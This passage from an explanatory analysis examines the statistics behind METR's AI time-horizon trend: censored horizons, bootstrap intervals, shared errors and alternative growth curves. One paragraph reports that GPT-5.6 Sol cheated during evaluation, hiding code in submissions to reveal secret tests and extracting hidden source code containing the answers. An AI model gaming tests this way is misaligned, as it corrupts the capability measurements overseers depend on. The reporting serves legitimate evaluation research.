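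"At least 16 hours" is a lower bound, which least squares cannot use. Entering it as exactly 16 hours makes the slope too shallow if the true horizon is longer, while leaving the model out discards the best evidence about the newest systems. Censored regression is designed for this kind of data, but it requires an assumption about how far the true value is likely to be above the limit.

Adding Mythos Preview at 16 hours to the series with Claude Opus 4.6 shortens the doubling time for 2023 onwards from 125 days to 122. Using the bottom of its interval instead would give 127 days, and using the top would give 113. One such point changes the slope only modestly, but every stronger model would run into the same limit on what the task suite can measure. At 131 days per doubling, a record of 16 hours in April 2026 would grow to about 53 hours by late November, far beyond the longest task in the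 suite. If METR had kept plotting horizons near the limit, the line would have started to flatten even if the models kept improving at the same rate.

METR mostly stopped adding points to its chart. Mythos Preview was the last model on the version that Nguyen and Fithian analysed in October. In August 2026, METR's page still listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without horizon estimates. METR's general explanation for such gaps is limited capacity, since one evaluation involves about a thousand runs and usually takes at least one or two weeks.

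A missing record in the middle of a series has little effect on the fitted slope. Leaving three out of the Time Horizon 1.0 fit from 2023 changed its doubling time by about a day. Missing models at the end of a series leave the current growth rate uncertain, because no later models constrain the line.

The next difficulty was cheating. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) reports that a Time Horizon 1.1 measurement of the OpenAI model, begun in June, depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on its standard scaffold. Counting these attempts as failures gives a shorter horizon than counting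 them as successes, and at the top of the suite a few tasks can change the estimate by hours.

By September, METR was relying on a few hard tasks to judge how far a model could speed up AI research. Its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists five, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly and a task that involves rating philosophical and conceptual arguments.

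METR updated the chart on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published results for newer public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. The article also reports that the update found some capabilities still improving exponentially. It describes the original chart as showing a doubling every four months, which matches METR's figure for the period since 2023, but the original fit, from 2019, gave seven months.

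The new tasks allow longer horizons to be measured, but progress on the open-ended ones is harder to convert into a horizon. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Even so, Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

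Longer tasks also create a new join in the data, much like the one between SWAA and HCAST at the start of the series. If a line combines older models' horizons on the old tasks with the latest models' horizons on the new ones, its accuracy depends on how well the two sets of tasks match. If the new set made every horizon from o3 onwards twice as long as the old one would have, the doubling time in the 2024 fit would fall from 132 days to 100. If it made them half as long, perhaps because open-ended work is harder for models than other work that takes humans the same time, the doubling time would rise to 192 days. METR can measure the mismatch by running some older models on the new tasks, as it did for Time Horizon 1.1.

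## How the confidence intervals are built and what they leave out

METR publishes most of its doubling times with a 95% confidence interval. For the full series of March 2025, the estimate is 212 days, with an interval of 171 to 249. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks ended up in the test set and in how the models' attempts at them turned out. It leaves out uncertainty about which releases belong in the fit, how long the tasks take people, and whether the trend is a straight line.

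### Resampling families, tasks and runs

METR can't build thousands of new task sets to see how much the doubling time varies between them. It imitates this with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing data. Each draw is with replacement, so some items come up several times and others not at all. Kwa and colleagues draw at three levels, which makes theirs a hierarchical bootstrap:

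1. Draw task families, as many as the original set contains.
2. Within each of those families, draw tasks.
3. For each of those tasks, draw from a model's eight or so runs.
4. Recompute the family weights and refit every model's logistic curve, which gives a new set of horizons.
5. Fit a straight line through the new horizons and record its doubling time.

They repeat this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the doubling times form the interval. According to Thomas Kwa's January note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026), the whole analysis takes about 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for the bootstrap.

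The resampling draws families first because tasks within a family resemble each other. Drawing tasks independently would ignore this and make the interval too narrow. The third level, which redraws the runs within each task, matters for tasks that a model passes only some of the time. If the model succeeded in four of eight runs, a redraw usually gives between two and six successes.

The horizon estimates for the oldest models depend on very few task families. The original 170 tasks fall into about 58 families, counting each RE-Bench problem as one, and only five belong to SWAA. A typical sample misses about 37% of the families, which leaves three SWAA families to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3. If families are drawn regardless of suite, about one sample in 190 contains no SWAA tasks, and neither model then has any successes from which METR could estimate a horizon.

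### Errors that several models share

The interval around a single horizon has usually extended about a factor of two in each direction, while the interval around the March 2025 doubling time extends less than 20%. Kwa and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that the models share, which move the fitted line up or down without changing its slope.

But the models' errors are only partly shared. Kwa and colleagues measured how much better or worse each model did on each task than the task's length would predict, and found an average correlation of 0.40 between models. The oldest and newest models also have almost no informative tasks in common.

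The next table shows how much this matters for the eleven models of March 2025. It assumes a standard error of half a doubling in each horizon, which is roughly what METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet imply. The first three rows differ only in the pattern of sharing. They are new calculations, as are any others in this section without a named source.

| How the models share their errors | 95% interval for the doubling time (days) |
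|---|---|
| All eleven share one error | No variation from 212 |
| Every model has its own error | 195 to 233 |
| The first three share one error, the other eight another | 182 to 255 |
| METR's bootstrap | 171 to 249 |

METR's interval is about twice as wide as it would be if the errors were independent, and about as wide as the one in the third row. An error shared by the models at one end of the series doesn't average out, so it tilts the line more than independent errors of the same size would. Shared errors therefore make the slope more certain only if the early and late models have the same ones.

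A confidence interval for the slope requires each bootstrap sample to use the same draw of tasks for all the models. METR says it runs the bootstrap independently for each model, which is enough for an interval around one model's horizon. If METR also drew separate tasks for each model when estimating the slope, the models' errors would become independent and the interval would probably be much narrower than the one METR reports.

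The slope has a smaller percentage uncertainty than the individual horizons, but errors in either can shift a forecast by similar amounts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is 7.5 doublings short of a working month. If the doubling time were 249 days instead of 212, models would reach a one-month horizon nine months later. Halving the starting horizon would delay it by seven months. Both errors are within METR's intervals.

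### The published intervals

METR's comparison of its two task sets gives intervals for three fits, and the two versions of the paper give one each.

| Data | First year of fit | Doubling time (days) | 95% interval (days) | Width relative to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version of the paper, March 2025 | 2019 | 212 | 171 to 249 | 37% |
| Revised paper | 2019 | 207 | 166 to 240 | 36% |
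| Time Horizon 1.0, late 2025 | 2019 | 196 | 162 to 223 | 31% |
| Time Horizon 1.0, late 2025 | 2023 | 165 | 129 to 211 | 50% |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 2023 | 131 | 107 to 161 | 41% |
| Time Horizon 1.0, late 2025 | 2024 | 109 | None given | – |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 2024 | 89 | None given | – |

The full-series interval narrowed during 2025 as new releases lengthened the series. Starting the fit in 2023 makes the interval much wider relative to the estimate, but Time Horizon 1.1 offsets part of this widening by increasing the number of tasks outside SWAA from 104 to 162. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, the larger task set should have narrowed the interval by a fifth. It narrowed by about a sixth.

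The two shortest doubling times, 109 and 89 days, have no confidence interval. These estimates most need one because they come from the shortest range of release dates.

On the Time Horizon 1.0 tasks, the intervals for the 2019 and 2023 fits overlap from 162 to 211 days, but overlap is a weak test of whether the speed-up could be chance. The two fits share fourteen releases and most of their tasks, so a sample that steepens one line will often steepen the other. A better test would record the difference between the two slopes in each of the 10,000 samples, but the published tables give only the separate intervals. Kwa and colleagues called a similar gap in the revised paper, between 207 days and 172, within the margin of error.

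### What every sample has in common

All 10,000 samples use the same releases, release dates and human task times. They also all use a logistic curve for each model's results and a straight line for the trend.

The confidence intervals keep the set of releases fixed, so they don't account for how arbitrary the selection is. Kwa's note says it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% above the previous best. Yet such differences decide which models METR's trend includes. GPT-4o, for example, qualified by beating the previous record by only 8%.

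As a check on the dates, Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis with estimates of when each model was trained. For tasks with at least two human times, they also tried using only the fastest or only the slowest. They found that these changes had little effect on their results.

The choice of a logistic curve seems to have little effect on the slope. In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, Gulyas (2026) replaced it with isotonic regression, which assumes only that the success rate does not rise as tasks get longer. For 18 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, this changed the doubling time from 121 days to 130. Individual models' horizons can change much more; isotonic regression gives o1-preview a horizon of 46.5 minutes, about twice METR's original figure.

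Errors in the human task times are more worrying. Random errors largely average out, and Kwa reports that adding independent noise to the times barely changed the results. He also argues that errors related to task length would not change the long-run doubling time much, because the longest tasks take about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a range of 13 doublings. If METR had overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, the slope would be off by about 8%.

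His colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out a weakness in this argument. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The frontier models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 span only 5.7 doublings on the original tasks. A twofold error in estimated length that builds up over that range would change the slope since 2023 by about 17%, and the bootstrap intervals would not reflect it.

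### Resampling the releases too

A separate sensitivity analysis in the paper varies some things that the bootstrap keeps fixed. Kwa and colleagues perturbed their data 10,000 times for each source of uncertainty and recorded when the trend would reach a working month of 167 hours. They resampled the releases to account for the limited number of models. To account for noise in the human times, they multiplied each task's length by a random factor that reflected how much people's recorded times varied. They also tried different task weights and different strengths for the penalty in the logistic fit.

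Tasks and runs still contributed most of the uncertainty. With all sources combined, the 80% interval for the date ran from late 2028 to early 2031, with a central estimate of late 2029 in the first version of the paper. If growth instead followed the 2024–2025 trend, half the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028. Kwa and colleagues had much less confidence in that trend, which was based on six models.

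Drawing eleven releases with replacement leaves out GPT-2 in 35% of samples, and both GPT-2 and GPT-3 in 11%. Resampling the releases still widened the interval comparatively little, because even the 181-day doubling time fitted without either model is inside the interval from resampling only tasks and runs.

The two-year range for the date also reflects errors in the overall level of the horizons, which do not affect the slope. The analysis assumes that the past trend continues and that METR's tasks represent real work. Kwa and colleagues say most of their uncertainty comes from doubts about these assumptions.

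### Scatter among the releases

Ordinary regression has its own standard error for the slope. It depends on how far the releases scatter around the line and on how widely their dates spread:

$$\mathrm{SE}(b) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{S}}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{\sum_i e_i^2}{n-2}$$

As before, $e_i$ is a model's distance from the line, and $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between each release date and the average release date. The typical scatter around the line, in doublings, is $s$. For the eleven models of March 2025, $s$ is 0.51 and the standard error of the doubling time is about 10 days. METR's bootstrap interval implies a standard error of about 20 days, so in the full series the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the scatter among releases.

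The next table gives the same calculation for shorter windows, using the dates and horizons in *AI Doubling Rate* and METR's values for the newest models. The fourth column compares the slope's standard error with that of the 2019 fit, assuming the releases scatter equally in every window. The last column makes the same comparison using each window's actual scatter.

| Fit | Releases | Scatter (doublings) | Standard error relative to 2019 fit, for equal scatter | 95% regression interval (days) |
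|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2025 | 11 | 0.51 | 1 | 192 to 237 |
| 2023 to February 2025 | 8 | 0.45 | 3.8 | 153 to 333 |
| 2024 to February 2025 | 6 | 0.27 | 9.7 | 87 to 191 |
| 2019 to November 2025 | 17 | 0.59 | 1 | 180 to 215 |
| 2023 to November 2025 | 14 | 0.46 | 2.7 | 143 to 197 |
| 2024 to November 2025 | 12 | 0.27 | 4.4 | 117 to 150 |

In March 2025, the six releases since the start of 2024 were consistent with growth having either more than doubled in speed or hardly changed. By November there were twice as many releases over a much longer period, and the regression interval had narrowed to 117 to 150 days. METR's figure of 109 days falls outside that interval, probably because it comes from a different selection of models. Neither the regression interval nor the bootstrap accounts for uncertainty about which releases to include.

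The low scatter since 2024 comes partly from METR's rule for choosing frontier models. A release enters the fit only if it beats the record, so no point can fall below the one before it. When releases come a month or two apart, this rule removes many of the low points that would otherwise widen the interval. In the full series, some of the scatter comes from the change in growth rate, which a single straight line can't follow. The regression formula, like BIC, also treats the releases as independent, which they are not.

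METR's bootstrap intervals widen when the fit starts in 2023 instead of 2019, but less than the equal-scatter column would suggest. The late-2025 interval is 1.64 to 2.25 doublings a year for the fit from 2019 and 1.73 to 2.83 for the fit from 2023, so the second is 1.8 times as wide. It would be 2.7 times as wide if the errors were independent and equal in size.

The likely reason is that the estimates for models with similar horizons depend on the same tasks. Removing GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 shortens the range of dates, which makes the slope less certain, but it also removes the models whose errors have the least in common with the rest. Among the models since GPT-4, more of the error is shared by all of them and cancels out of the slope.

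A simple calculation gives about the right size for this effect. If the gap between two models' errors grows with the distance between their horizons, as in a random walk, the uncertainty in the slope rises only with the square root of the factor by which the window shrinks. The series from 2019 is 2.5 times as long as the one from 2023, so the slope fitted to the shorter series would be about 1.6 times as uncertain, since 1.6 is the square root of 2.5.

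Adding the regression uncertainty to the bootstrap uncertainty as if the two were independent would widen METR's late-2025 interval by about 11% for the fit from 2019 and 15% for the fit from 2023. These figures overstate the widening, because measurement errors in individual horizons contribute to both uncertainties and are counted twice.

### Comparing results from overlapping task sets

METR cautions that the old interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, which matters when judging the fall from 165 days to 131. The new set kept 155 of the old tasks, 53 of them altered, so the two estimates should agree more closely than the interval implies.

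The slope behaves roughly like an average over the tasks outside SWAA. On that approximation, the difference between the two estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.2 doublings a year if the altered tasks count as old, and 0.3 if they count as new. The actual difference was 0.58, about two to three times as much. Chance therefore explains the difference poorly, which supports METR's view that the new tasks come from a somewhat different distribution of difficulty.

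Overlapping confidence intervals don't rule out a real difference when both sets of scores come from the same tasks. METR compared its old testing software, Vivaria, with its new software, Inspect. GPT-4o's intervals on the original tasks overlap heavily, at 4.2 to 18.1 minutes under Vivaria and 2.8 to 12.4 under Inspect, but most of their width comes from the choice of tasks, which was the same for both. When METR compared the scores task by task, both GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria.

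### Other growth curves

The bootstrap fits a straight line to every sample, so its interval describes the slope of a straight line even if the real trend is curved. Jonas Moss tested other shapes in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of the Time Horizon 1.1 data. Instead of estimating the horizons first and then fitting the trend, as METR does, Moss estimates the AI models' abilities, the difficulty of each task and the trend together, and allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

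With a straight-line trend, Moss finds a doubling time of 4.3 months (about 131 days), with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 3.7 to 5.1 months (113 to 155 days). The estimate matches METR's figure since 2023, and the interval is about a fifth narrower than METR's. Moss warns that the interval is too narrow because the model treats the human task times as known.

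Moss compared the straight line with a quadratic curve, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four predicted the task results about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. The straight line reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 and the quadratic in November 2027, while the curve that levels off almost never reaches it. The straight line reaches a 125-year horizon in July 2032 and the quadratic in December 2029. Moss probably means a calendar month of about 730 hours, so the one-month dates are not comparable with METR's.

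Kwa replied that METR has data going back to 2019 and that some of these curves looked unlikely to fit the earlier trend. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. When Moss added the older models, the data showed a visible kink that a single smooth trend fit poorly, but the four curves still had similar predictive scores. Moss thought it better to leave the older models out.

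Moss's score is probably a weak test of the trend's shape, because it measures how well the statistical model predicts results on individual tasks, and an AI model's other results already reveal most of its ability. Fitting curves directly to the horizons separates the straight line from the alternatives more clearly. The next table shows these fits for the seventeen frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.5, using the original Time Horizon 1.0 values. The dates in the last column are calculated by extending each curve from its own fitted level rather than from the newest model's measured horizon.

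| Curve through log horizon | Sum of squared distances | BIC (lower is better) | Doubling time in November 2025 (days) | Working month (167 hours) reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5.24 | −14.4 | 196 | February 2029 |
| Straight line with a bend in May 2024 | 2.07 | −24.5 | 134 | November 2027 |
| Quadratic | 2.31 | −25.5 | 140 | November 2027 |

The quadratic fits as well as the bent line and has one fewer parameter. Its doubling time falls gradually, from 364 days in February 2019 to 140 in November 2025. These horizons therefore favour a speed-up but can't show whether it came suddenly in 2024 or built up over several years. The two curves give the same date for a horizon of one working month, and their dates for a working year of 2,000 hours differ by only three months. The straight line gives dates 15 months later for the month and about two years later for the year.

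The evidence for a curve is recent. With the eleven models of March 2025, the quadratic's BIC was only about one point better than the straight line's, which is too little to justify the extra parameter. Kwa and colleagues reasonably chose a straight line for the data they had, and their bootstrap could not have shown that a line would fit less well by November.

METR also considered curves that eventually level off, but the early part of such a curve looks exponential. METR notes that small differences in the data can then produce very different ceilings. Kwa and colleagues argue that an AI able to do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before such a system arrived. Kwa's note adds that there is little data on how sharply growth would accelerate. In the AI Futures timelines model, a forecast that depends on horizon growth,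 changing the single parameter that controls this acceleration can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.
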